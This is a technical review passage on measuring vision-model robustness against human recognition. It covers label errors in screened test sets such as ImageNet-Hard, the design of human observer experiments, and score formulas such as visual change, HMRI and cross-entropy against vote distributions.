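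On other image sets the curve tends to predict too few label errors. People's most common answer differs from the label on only 0.8% of CIFAR-10 test images, yet the strictest screens built from the more accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers kept 13 to 36 images, about half of them mislabelled. Averaged over all the CIFAR-10 screens, the prediction was off by 10.1 points. A likely reason is that these classifiers almost never fail on correctly labelled images, so the screens keep few of them alongside the mislabelled ones.

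Whether the curve's prediction for ImageNetV2 is too high or too low depends on who checks the labels. When Guo replaced the human relabelling with two AI models as judges, the estimate for the strictest screen was 53%, slightly below the 58% that the curve then predicted. Someone building a new test set can use the curve as a warning, but shouldn't quote its output as the test set's error rate.

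### Label errors in the released test sets

Replaying a rule on the validation set doesn't measure the errors in a released test set, because the test set's builders used other images and cleaned them by hand. About half of ImageNet-Hard can be checked directly. Guo matched 5,646 of its images to their originals in the validation set, and 5,464 of these have a clear annotation in ReImageNet. For 32% of those 5,464 images, none of the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts names an object in the photograph.

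The 32% is more than twice the builders' estimate of 14.7% for the whole set, though they don't describe how they made that estimate. In the second round of cleaning, the students saw only the images that one researcher had flagged, so that researcher alone judged the other 10,497. The 32% may even understate the problem for someone scoring against what people can see, because about a fifth of the matched images are corrupted copies, and ReImageNet's labels describe the scene before the corruption.

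The remaining images, mostly sketches and ObjectNet photographs, have not been relabelled in this way. One volunteer tried to label 200 of them without seeing any model's answer, could decide on 143, and judged 41% of those to be mislabelled. The figure for ObjectNet alone was 66%, but it is based on 32 photographs. ObjectNet's labels record what the photographer was told to photograph, so the volunteer may also have rejected labels that were true of the object but impossible to confirm from the picture.

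The same volunteer found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 ImageNet-A images they could decide on, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%. That is no worse than ImageNet's 11.1%, although the screen alone should have raised the share. The students' selection probably lowered it, since they kept only 80 of the 1,452 shortlisted dragonflies and could skip any doubtful image. But the volunteer marked another 60 images "unclear", so the share across all 200 could be anywhere from 7%, if all the unclear labels are correct, to 37%, if all are wrong.

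The evidence for these estimates is weak because it comes from one person's labels. On test images with known answers, the volunteer rejected no correct labels but accepted 4 of 14 wrong ones. Allowing for such errors raises the 41% estimate to 57%, with an interval from 40% to 90%.

Guo also used two multimodal language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted an image as mislabelled only if both rejected the label. On validation images that screens had selected, this check found 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the labels it rejected were wrong. On ImageNet-A it found only one of the 14 images that the volunteer had judged mislabelled. A builder who relied on the models would have reported an error rate of 4.0%.

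### What corrected answers do to the scores

There are two ways to correct the answers for the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, and they give very different impressions. *Lenient* rescoring keeps the original label and adds the classes that ReImageNet's annotators found. This raises the score of the best model, BEiTv2-L, from 62.5% to 70.5%. Lenient rescoring can't lower a model's score, because an answer that matches the original label still counts as correct even if that label is false.

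*Strict* rescoring accepts only the classes that annotators found and leaves out images with no ImageNet class. On the remaining 4,767 images, BEiTv2-L scored 64.3% with the original answers and 65.3% with strict rescoring. The interval for the change, −0.2 to 2.2 points, includes zero. About 26% of the model's errors became correct answers and 13% of its correct answers became errors, but these changes nearly cancel out because the model originally had more correct answers than errors.

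Rankings also changed little under strict rescoring, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. However, about half of BEiTv2-L's original errors were on images for which ImageNet-Hard accepted no correct answer, so a developer who studied those errors to find the model's weaknesses would have been misled. The original labels are therefore more reliable for ranking models than for interpreting their errors.

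Comparisons between families of models can change more. *Effective robustness* is how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test set exceeds what its standard accuracy predicts. On all of ImageNet-Hard, the 22 image-text models averaged −3.7 points of effective robustness with the original answers and +2.1 points with lenient corrections. The corrections would have changed a reader's conclusion about these models from unusually fragile to slightly robust.

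The change of sign is not well established. On the ImageNet half, where people made the corrections, the average rose only from −12.5 to −8.4. On the other sources it rose from +6.5 to +14.7, but there the two language models made the corrections, and an image-text model had suggested some of the classes they could choose. In both halves, the faulty labels had counted against image-text models. Guo suggests, but has not tested, that this is because CLIP did the screening, so the set collected wrong labels that models like CLIP don't reproduce.

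### Before releasing a screened test set

Guo's advice to builders is to measure the errors, publish corrected answers and report scores under both sets of labels. Together with the experience of the three earlier teams, it suggests this procedure:

1. Run the screen on the ImageNet validation set and report how many survivors are mislabelled according to each relabelling. If the screen restricts the classes, run it with all 1,000 as well.
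2. Draw a random sample of survivors from the new images and have several people label it, with "cannot tell" as an option. Include images with known answers to measure how many errors the labellers miss. Test any model judges on the same kind of image before relying on them.
3. Check the survivors themselves, including those that look fine to the first reviewer. In Guo's trial, at least 50 of 66 classifiers failed on 5,735 validation images, but the two relabellings agreed for only 444 of them that the image showed the labelled class and nothing else. On those 444, the 36 models outside the screen averaged 44%, compared with 22% on all 5,735 and 79% on the full validation set. The verified images were easier than the unverified ones but still hard.
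4. Publish every accepted answer for each image. Report accuracy with the original answers and with strict corrections, on the same images.
5. Name the models that did the screening and leave them out of the ranking. Mark their close relatives too, since a low score for an OpenCLIP model on ImageNet-Hard may mean only that it resembles CLIP.

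## Measuring what people can recognise

Observer-based scoring requires showing the altered images to people and recording their answers, and the results depend heavily on the procedure. Showing people a blurred terrier for a fifth of a second and having them pick one of 16 labels gives a different result from leaving the picture up and asking them to type what they see.

### Forced choice and "cannot tell"

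Most of these experiments use *forced choice*, in which people must pick from a short list of everyday categories such as "dog", "boat" and "clock". Everyone knows the categories, and nobody has to interpret typed answers. But people must also answer when they can't make anything out, so some of the right answers are lucky guesses. If a share $q$ of people recognise the object and the rest guess evenly among $k$ options, the share $a$ of right answers is

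$$a=q+\frac{1-q}{k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{a-1/k}{1-1/k}.$$

If 70% of answers are right, and people who don't recognise the object guess at random, about 68% of people recognised it when there were 16 options, but only 40% did when there were two. These figures are probably too high, because people rarely guess at random. Someone who sees a dark mass with four legs can rule out "boat" without recognising the object.

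Guessing causes more trouble when a tester looks at agreement on single images. Suppose ten people judge each image and the tester accepts any answer that at least seven of them give. A completely black image would pass by chance 34% of the time with two options, but about six times in a million with 16.

A "cannot tell" button lets people avoid guessing, but some press it more readily than others. A cautious person may press it for an outline they would have named correctly four times out of five. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used confidence ratings instead. Each of their two category labels had three buttons, for "certain", "hesitating" and "guessing". The ratings were informative, since the majority answer of the other people who saw an image predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time overall and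 about 93% of the time when that person was certain. With data like these, a tester can treat "guessing" as "cannot tell" after the experiment and check how much that choice affects the scores.

### Converting 1,000 classes to 16

Few people could learn 1,000 class names for an experiment, so testers group the ImageNet classes, often into 16 categories as in *LAION-C*. To convert a model's 1,000 probabilities into one of these categories, they can take the category of the most probable class, or choose the category with the highest total or average probability. These methods can give different answers. For example, if "dog" covers 100 breeds and "knife" covers one class, "dog" can have the highest total even when "knife" is the most probable class.

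| Model's probabilities | Top class | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for the knife class, 0.005 for each of the 100 breeds | knife | dog | knife |
| 0.9 for "beagle", 0.1 for the knife class | dog | dog | knife |

In theory, averaging is the correct rule if the experiment shows dogs and knives equally often and the model's probabilities are accurate, even though its result in the second row looks absurd. The training set had about 100 times as many dog photographs as knife photographs, which biases the model towards dogs. Averaging corrects for this difference in class frequencies between training and test, which is known as label shift. But a network's probabilities are often too inaccurate for this to work well. The tester should choose a rule before looking at the human results, and then check whether another rule would change the conclusion.

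Broad categories also change what the experiment measures. With 16 categories, it can show when the photograph becomes too dark for people to recognise a car, but not when they stop recognising a sports car, which happens earlier. Its results can't justify requiring a model to predict "sports car" for an image in which people could only recognise a car.

### How long people may look

People can reliably identify an object in an ordinary image in a glance of less than 200 milliseconds, according to research cited in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017). Many experiments therefore display each image for about that long and follow it with a *mask*, a pattern of random noise that cuts short further visual processing.

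The argument for limiting people in this way comes from Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Firestone borrows a distinction from cognitive science between what a system can do and what it does on a particular test. A person may fail because their eyes can't resolve a faint pattern, and a machine may fail because its list of answers lacks the right word. Neither failure shows that the underlying ability is missing. Firestone concludes that a comparison is fair only if both sides face similar constraints, so testers should limit people in the ways machines are limited, and vice versa.

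A masked glance is a reasonable match for a standard classifier, which processes an image in one pass through a fixed series of steps, but a poor one for a multimodal language model that reasons before it answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) recorded an average of nearly 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning per answer from Gemini 4 Neon. By Firestone's argument, people compared with that model should also have time to think.

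Where safety is at stake, there is a good case for giving people unlimited viewing time, whatever the model does. The aim is to find out whether the image contains enough information for a careful person to recognise the object, and a doctor can study a scan for minutes. Suppose 95% of people recognise an object with unlimited time and 75% do after a brief flash. A classifier that is right 80% of the time would pass if compared with people who saw the flash, but fail if compared with people who had unlimited time. A driver may have only a moment, but has been watching the road continuously, so a single flashed frame could still underestimate what they can recognise.

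*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) found that people were very good at naming rotated objects when they had enough time. The standard networks were unreliable, as were all the multimodal language models tested except Google's Gemini 1.5. When the researchers shortened the viewing time, people's accuracy fell to about the level of the networks, but they still made different mistakes. The researchers suggest that recognising an object from a strange angle takes extra mental steps, which a brief display cuts off.

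### Recruiting and checking observers

Laboratory studies usually test a few people on thousands of images each, with the same screen and viewing distance for everyone. This gives precise results for those people, but they may become unusually good at seeing through noise with practice. Online studies test many people for a few minutes each, on whatever screens they own. These samples are more varied, but some participants will click at random.

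Reznik and colleagues ran their experiment online. They paid participants $12 an hour for a session of about 20 minutes, with no time limit on any image. After five practice trials, each person judged 168 of the 1,008 test images, along with five *catch trials*, which are photographs with an obvious answer. The session ended with 30 images the person had already judged, to test whether their answers stayed the same. The researchers checked for errors on the catch trials, inconsistent repeats, answers given in under a second, and long runs of identical answers. They tuned this check in a pilot study and then applied it unchanged, so they couldn't adjust it to favour a particular result. It excluded four of 64 people.

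The number of people per image matters as much as the total number of answers. In this study, ten people judged each image. If 70% of the population would call a picture a dog, the share among ten random people will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, compared with about seven points for 40 people. Ten answers per image are enough for averages over a thousand images, but too few to tell whether a particular picture falls just above or just below a 70% threshold. Reznik and colleagues estimated their margins of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of both the people and the images, since a different selection of either would have changed the result.

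Testers should also avoid showing one person several versions of the same photograph. Someone who has already seen the clear picture of a teapot will recognise it under heavy blur, when someone who hasn't might see only a smudge.

The choice of images also affects people's scores. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, a 2026 study with ObjectNet photographs, used ten categories chosen to range from easy to difficult for networks, regardless of how difficult they were for people. It also excluded photographs in which the object was blurred, partly hidden or partly out of frame. This makes the comparison of object recognition cleaner, but the results show little about how people cope with blur.

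### Distorted photographs and trained observers

Robert Geirhos and colleagues made the best-known early comparison of people and neural networks on distorted photographs, in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They tested a small group of observers in a laboratory on 12 kinds of degradation, including noise, blur and reduced contrast, and collected about 83,000 answers. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the observer then had 1.5 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. People did better than three standard networks, including ResNet-152, on nearly all the degradations. Networks trained on one distortion beat people on it but barely improved on others. For example, training on noise that turns random pixels black or white did not help with noise that changes every pixel a little.

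Three years later the gap had narrowed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or restyled images. The best models, most of which had trained on very large collections, were more accurate than people on most of the sets. People again saw each image for only a fifth of a second, so the comparison was with what they could recognise at a glance. *LAION-C* gave people 2.5 seconds, and the best models were still more accurate on three of its six distortions.

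A model can become more accurate and still fail on different images from people. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) developed error consistency, the $\kappa$ that Li and colleagues later used in *LAION-C*, to measure how much the two sets of failures overlap. A $\kappa$ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means exactly the same failures.

Error consistency ($\kappa$) can mislead. It can't reach 1 unless the model and the person are equally accurate. If the model is right on 90% of images and the person on 60%, $\kappa$ can't exceed 0.29, even if the person missed every image that the model missed. When both are nearly perfect, the result depends on very few images. If each misses 20 of 1,000 images, one more shared miss raises $\kappa$ by 0.05. Answers are also scored against fixed labels, so a teapot labelled "clock" counts as a shared error whether both say "teapot" or one says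 "teapot" and the other says "boat". Wrong labels can therefore make a model look more like people than it is. Testers who want to know whether a model gives the same answers as people should compare the answers directly.

In the 2021 comparison, models still missed different images than people did, and even quite different models tended to miss the same images as each other. Training on much more data often brought a model's errors closer to people's. A model's error consistency with people is best judged against the error consistency between two people, since people don't all miss the same images either.

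*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compares people and models on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The team trained five people to tell the classes apart. They gave tens of thousands of images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2 multiple valid labels, then tested the five people and a large set of models with multi-label scoring. Only the newest models matched the best person. On the 590 classes that are objects rather than animals or plants, people led the best model by about four percentage points on ImageNet and about ten on ImageNetV2.

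People were equally accurate on the two sets, whereas every model was less accurate on ImageNetV2. Engstrom and colleagues had found that the ImageNetV2 images were less obvious to crowd workers, which explained most of the models' drop. The two findings are compatible because an image that crowd workers hesitate over in a quick yes-or-no vote may be no harder for someone who knows the classes and has time to look. But crowd workers' votes can then support the view that the images got harder, while the accuracy of people who know the classes can support the view that the models are fragile.

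### Shape without surface detail

Models do much worse than people when an image shows an object's overall shape and little else. For example, in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018), a trained network could not classify outline drawings or glass figurines but recognised some silhouettes. Other researchers gave pictures of one object the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People nearly always went by the shape and answered "cat". *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that networks trained on ImageNet went by the surface in 57.1% to 82.8% of cases, depending on the network.

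A much larger comparison appeared in *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some versions were black silhouettes, which kept only the outline. Others were patches of texture, such as fur, with the outline removed. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of objects, which kept the local detail but destroyed the large outline. No network matched people's pattern of results across all conditions, and people did better than every network when only the silhouette was available.

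In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on outlines broken into small line segments or dots of light. The outlines showed objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. Every person and network scored perfectly on the original colour photographs. On the fragmented outlines, people's accuracy ranged from roughly 20% to 80% depending on how much of the outline was missing, while most networks stayed only slightly above the 8% expected from guessing. Part of this gap could come from the procedure. People saw a very sparse version of each picture first and then fuller ones until they could name it, so they could form a guess and refine it. A network that receives each image separately cannot do this. The procedure is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because the networks did badly even on the fuller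 outlines.

Silhouettes and outlines may also exaggerate the problem for ordinary images, where shading reveals shape too. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, rendered 120,000 pictures of 3D objects covered in the wrong texture, with and without shading and shadows. Without shading, people named the shape correctly 87% of the time, compared with 35% for five strong networks. With shading, people still did better, but the gap was smaller. As Cutler and colleagues acknowledge, they told people whether to name the shape or the texture but gave the networks no instruction. That should have helped people, but it can't explain the whole gap, because the networks named either the shape or the texture correctly in only about 61% of cases.

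Shading helped people most with objects seen from unusual angles, but it helped networks most with the usual views. Cutler and colleagues take this to mean that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional shape, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. The result fits that explanation, but a network could also do better on the usual views because it saw more of them in training.

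Networks differ widely in how well they use overall shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests this with pairs of images made of the same local pieces, arranged differently so that each image shows a different object. A network that uses only the pieces can't recognise both objects. Across 86 models, the best scores came from self-supervised and image-text models such as DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. Blocking the connections between distant parts of the image destroyed this ability, which suggests that the better models combine information from across the image. Results from networks trained only on ImageNet are therefore a poor basis for claims about all current models.

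### Images that divide attack-resistant classifiers

Reznik and colleagues looked for images on which people and models disagree, instead of removing detail from photographs. They used four classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes designed to cause errors. For each image, they took two of these classifiers and two of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier gave high confidence to the first class and the other to the second. For each of the 1,008 resulting images, people chose between the two class names.

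On images made to target them, the classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the answers, which is about the 50% expected by chance. The majority answer of the other participants matched people's answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, no classifier did reliably better than chance.

On every image, the two targeted classifiers give opposite answers, so each person agrees with one and disagrees with the other. The four agreement rates therefore have to average 50%, but they could have been far apart. In a simulation where people judged the images as one of the classifiers did, that classifier agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. The actual rates, all near 50%, show that none of the four classifiers is much closer to people than the others, but their average doesn't measure how far the four as a group are from people.

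A better measure comes from another 17 attack-resistant classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Comparing the models with individuals is fairer than comparing them with the group's majority, because models often agree more with the majority than with any one member. The 14-point gap was measured on strange generated images from eight classes, chosen because good classifiers disagreed about them. It would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

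Classifiers that resisted attacks better didn't agree with people more often. With only 17 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But the result is consistent with Tramèr and colleagues' finding that a handwritten-digit classifier with a guarantee against small pixel changes could still keep its original prediction after a digit had been turned into another one.

### Visual questions that people find easy

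Multimodal language models can both name the main object in a picture and answer questions about the picture, and several 2026 test sets collect questions that people answer easily but models often get wrong. Most of the images are undamaged, but the questions show which visual skills the newest models still lack. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 questions that require looking back and forth across an image, for example to count connected regions. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, answered 10.6% correctly.

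Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, collected 2,876 questions with short answers, on subjects such as text in images, charts and crossing lines. They kept a question only if three people had each answered it correctly on their own, then removed those that models had already mastered. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models they tested, answering 65.6% of the questions correctly at least once in three tries. No model scored above 27.5% on counting.

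These figures don't mean that people would score 100%. If everyone had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, three people would all be right on 73% of the questions, and keeping only those would give the three a score of 100%. Three new people would still miss one in ten. Removing the questions that models had mastered lowers the models' scores, as a failure screen does. The same GPT-6 Astra was right 96.8% of the time on a single try in *Humanity's First Exam*, which is also meant to be easy for people. A low score on a set filtered this way therefore identifies a weakness, such as counting, but doesn't measure how often that weakness shows up in everyday images.

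Kelly and colleagues started *Humanity's First Exam* with 315 questions, after discarding any that a panel of leading models always answered correctly. Four people attempted each question with pen and paper but no calculator or web search, and 80.3% of their answers were right. The team kept only questions that at least three of the four had answered correctly, then removed those with unclear wording or answers, which left 136. People's accuracy on these was 90.8%. It couldn't have been below 75%, because the team had used the same answers to choose the questions. If people had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, this selection rule alone would have raised their measured accuracy to 87.5%. New participants would probably score below 90.8% on the same 136 questions.

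The team wrote three variants of each of the 136 questions, which brought the final set to 544, 316 of them with an image. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, above the human figure. Vision was the weakest area for models and the strongest for people, who did worst on mathematics and reasoning. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to reduce them. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of question groups it answered reliably fell by 42.4 percentage points in mathematics but by only 3.1 in vision.

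"Reliably" here means answering all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers per group of versions. GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 92.4% of the groups and the weakest model for 18.6%. Kelly and colleagues present the shortfall as a failure on elementary tasks, but they didn't test people the same way. Each person answered a question once and never saw its variants. Someone who is right 90.8% of the time, and whose errors are random, would have only a 21% chance of getting 16 answers in a row right. People's errors may cluster on particular questions, which would raise that figure, but nearly all of them were slips rather than faults in the questions, and slips can happen on any question. To find out whether people are more reliable than the best models, a tester would have to give people all 16 trials too.

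## Turning human judgements into a pass mark or a score

A tester can use people's answers on altered images to set a pass mark, meaning the amount of alteration a model must withstand, or to calculate a score that compares the model with people. Hu and colleagues proposed a pass mark in 2022, based on the rule that a change which doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the model's either. To apply this rule, a tester needs a scale for measuring change and must find out how much change people tolerate.

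### Visual change

Severity settings make a poor scale, since the same brightening can make the car in a dark photograph easier to see and wash out the car in a pale one. Hu and colleagues instead measure *visual change*, a number from 0 to 1 for how much visible information an alteration has removed. They calculate it from Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that uses a statistical model of human vision to estimate how much information a viewer could get from an image. VIF is the estimate for the altered image $x'$ divided by the estimate for the original $x$, and visual change is

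$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\max\big(0,\;1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\big).$$

VIF rises above 1 if the alteration improves the picture, and visual change is then set to 0. Hu and colleagues also set it to 0 when the alteration is invisible according to a second formula. Among their altered pictures of cars, a brightened one has a visual change of 0.507 and a blurred one 0.985, yet people easily recognise the car in both.

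### The human-tolerated range

The *human-tolerated range* is the range of visual change that does not make people's recognition worse. Hu and colleagues estimated it for eight alterations, which they chose using a safety checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision. They made 1,000 altered ImageNet photographs for each alteration. About 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk saw the images for a fifth of a second each and answered "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image, altered or original, which gave 80,000 answers.

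The team then grouped the altered images into intervals by amount of visual change and calculated people's accuracy in each. The range for correctness, $t_c$, ends where accuracy first falls below its level on the original images, according to a statistical test. The range for unchanged predictions, $t_p$, ends where people's answers first match those for the originals less often than they do for the least altered images.

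| Alteration | Correctness, $t_c$ | Unchanged predictions, $t_p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The paper's running text gives 0.80 and 0.86 for brightness. With contrast, people's answers began to change at 0.28, but their accuracy did not start to fall until 0.77, so the early changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right must have roughly cancelled out.

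These limits mark where a loss of accuracy becomes detectable, which may be some way past where it begins. For example, if people are 95% accurate on the originals and an interval contains 100 answers, accuracy in that interval could fall to 91% without a standard test detecting it. A smaller experiment can miss larger losses, so it tends to produce a wider range and a more demanding pass mark.

### Two requirements and 13 models

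The first requirement, *correctness-preservation*, is that a model $f$ must be at least as accurate on altered images within the range as on the originals:

$$P\big(f(x')=y \mid \Delta_v\le t_c\big)\;\ge\;P\big(f(x)=y\big).$$

The second, *prediction-preservation*, is that the model must keep its answers as often across the range as it does under barely visible changes, up to a small amount $\varepsilon$:

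$$P\big(f(x')=f(x) \mid \Delta_v\le t_p\big)\;\ge\;P\big(f(x')=f(x)\mid \Delta_v\le\varepsilon\big).$$

For frost, $t_c$ is 0.84 and $t_p$ is 0.91. The first requirement uses fixed-label scoring and the second uses prediction consistency. People therefore decide how far the test extends, but not which answer is correct. The second requirement needs no labels, so it can be used on pictures from a camera in use.

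Neither requirement sets a minimum accuracy. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, ResNet-50 correctly classifies one of three original photographs and two of six brightened copies, so it meets the first requirement with an accuracy of 33%. It fails the second because its answer stays the same for only five of the six copies, compared with three out of three under the mildest brightening. A tester should add a separate accuracy threshold.

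Hu and colleagues checked 13 models, some on ImageNet and some on CIFAR-10, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. This result is less bad than it sounds. On ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy at telling cars from other things fell from 99.53% to 99.08%. The drop of 0.45 points had a standard error of 0.61, so it could easily be chance. But a model passes only if the drop plus 1.645 standard errors is zero or less. ResNet-50 would therefore have had to score at least 1.0 point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which would put its accuracy above 100%.

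People's range therefore continues until the data show a loss, whereas a model passes only if the data show that it has none. Even a model that truly lost nothing would pass only about one time in 20. A fairer rule would set a small acceptable loss in advance, such as one percentage point, and pass a model only if the data show that its loss is smaller.

On CIFAR-10, some of the losses were too large to dismiss in this way. RLAT, a network trained to resist attacks, fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. On CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, it ranked first of seven for JPEG compression, but it ranked fifth by the size of its loss over the range of compression that humans tolerate. Hu and colleagues attribute such differences to the older test's emphasis on mild alterations.

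### Accuracy over the whole range

A pass mark doesn't show how far a model falls short, and it requires nothing of the model beyond the range. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a score that covers every amount of visual change:

$$R_a=\int_0^1 P\big(f(x')=y\mid \Delta_v=v\big)\,dv .$$

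The score is the area under a curve of accuracy against visual change. If a model is right 90% of the time for visual changes up to 0.5 and 40% of the time from 0.5 to 1, the area is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.4=0.65$. Replacing the label $y$ with the model's own answer on the original image gives the equivalent score for prediction consistency.

For each of 14 corruptions, Shen and colleagues estimated the curve by altering 50,000 images with randomly chosen settings, sorting them into 40 bins by amount of visual change, and fitting a smooth curve that never rises. For comparison, 7,718 people sorted images, each shown for a fifth of a second, into 16 categories, giving about 70,000 answers on altered images and 50,000 on originals.

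ImageNet-C, with its five fixed severities, leaves much of this scale untested. For the nine corruptions that both tests include, it covers between 33% of the scale (motion blur and glass blur) and 59% (brightness). Shen and colleagues counted a bin of the scale as covered if it held at least 20 images. Almost all of the ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise have a visual change above 0.5.

These gaps change how models rank. Two versions of the NoisyMix network have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one is clearly better over the whole scale. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 trained only on photographs repainted in other styles beats a version also trained on ordinary photographs, but it loses to that version over the whole scale. This is probably because ordinary photographs help most with lightly altered images, which ImageNet-C mostly leaves out.

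The area weights all amounts of visual change equally, so the nearly unrecognisable images between 0.9 and 1.0 count as much as the nearly perfect ones between 0 and 0.1. No camera is likely to produce them in equal proportions. Shen and colleagues suggest using other weights when the application needs them, such as more weight on heavy snow for a system in the Arctic.

### How far a model falls short of people or exceeds them

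Two models can have the same area even if one fails early and the other late. Shen and colleagues therefore compare a model's curve with people's point by point. Let $A_h$ and $A_m$ be the areas under the human and model curves. The human lead, $A_{h>m}$, is the area between the curves wherever people do better, and the model lead, $A_{m>h}$, is the area wherever the model does better. The *Human-Relative Model Robustness Index* and the *Model Robustness Superiority Index* are

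$$\mathrm{HMRI}=1-\frac{A_{h>m}}{A_h},\qquad \mathrm{MRSI}=\frac{A_{m>h}}{A_m}.$$

Suppose the human area is 0.80, the human lead 0.16 and the model lead 0.02. The model's area is then $0.80-0.16+0.02=0.66$. Its HMRI is $1-0.16/0.80=0.80$, so it reproduces 80% of human performance. An HMRI of 1 would mean people never outperform the model. Its MRSI is $0.02/0.66\approx0.03$, so about 3% of its area lies above the human curve.

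The table gives accuracy results for a standard ResNet-50. The human areas can be calculated from the other three columns, because $A_h\times\mathrm{HMRI}$ and $A_m\times(1-\mathrm{MRSI})$ both equal the area that lies under both curves.

| Corruption | Human area | ResNet-50's area | HMRI | MRSI | HMRI after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
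| Glass blur | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Frost | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

The retraining used about 12,000 images with the same kinds of corruption as the test, so those gains may not extend to other corruptions.

None of the 21 networks reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy under Gaussian noise. The best three, which included the self-supervised DINOv2, beat people only when visual change was above 0.85. The gap between networks and people was widest for blur.

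Those three models made more consistent predictions than people under the same noise at every amount of change, but the comparison favours the models. Nobody saw two versions of one photograph, so the human figure compares answers from different people. People sometimes disagree even about identical pictures, while a deterministic network always gives the same answer for the same picture. A fair comparison would show each person both versions, with enough time in between to forget the first.

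These models date from 2024 or earlier. Li and colleagues found with *LAION-C* that newer ones have overtaken people on some kinds of image damage, a result that *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) treats as a paradigm shift. Models may have remained weak on blur for longer. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found that models usually beat people on clear or barely altered images, but that people were often still ahead when a filter had removed most of the fine detail. As more models pass people, HMRI will no longer distinguish between those models, because it can't exceed 1, and MRSI will become the more informative index.

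### Scoring against a spread of votes

All these scores treat one answer per image as correct, even when people disagree. To record the disagreement, Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, and released them as CIFAR-10H. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so some are ambiguous even when unaltered.

A tester can compare a model's probabilities with the votes directly. If $q_k$ is the share of people who chose class $k$ and $f_k$ the model's probability for it, two common scores for an image are

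$$\text{cross-entropy}=-\sum_k q_k\log f_k,\qquad \text{Brier score}=\sum_k (f_k-q_k)^2 .$$

Lower is better for both. Here are three invented models on a picture that 60% of people call a cat and 40% a dog.

| Model's probabilities | Top answer | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 0.60, dog 0.40 | cat | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Cat 0.45, dog 0.55 | dog | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Cat 0.99, dog 0.01 | cat | 1.85 | 0.30 |

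The second model is wrong by majority vote but scores much better than the third, which is right but far too confident. Even the first model has a cross-entropy of 0.67, so average cross-entropy will be higher on a test set where annotators disagree more, regardless of the model. The Brier score doesn't have this problem.

Peterson and colleagues also propose a simpler measure, second-best accuracy, which is how often the model's second choice matches people's. Training networks on people's votes instead of single labels raised it by about 5%. It also raised ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of images more distant from the training data.

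Scoring a model by how closely it matches people's votes suits software that describes pictures better than a system that reports what is actually there. If the animal is a cat, and 40% of people say "dog" only because the picture is so small, the third model gets the worst score even though its answer is the best.

### Calibration against people

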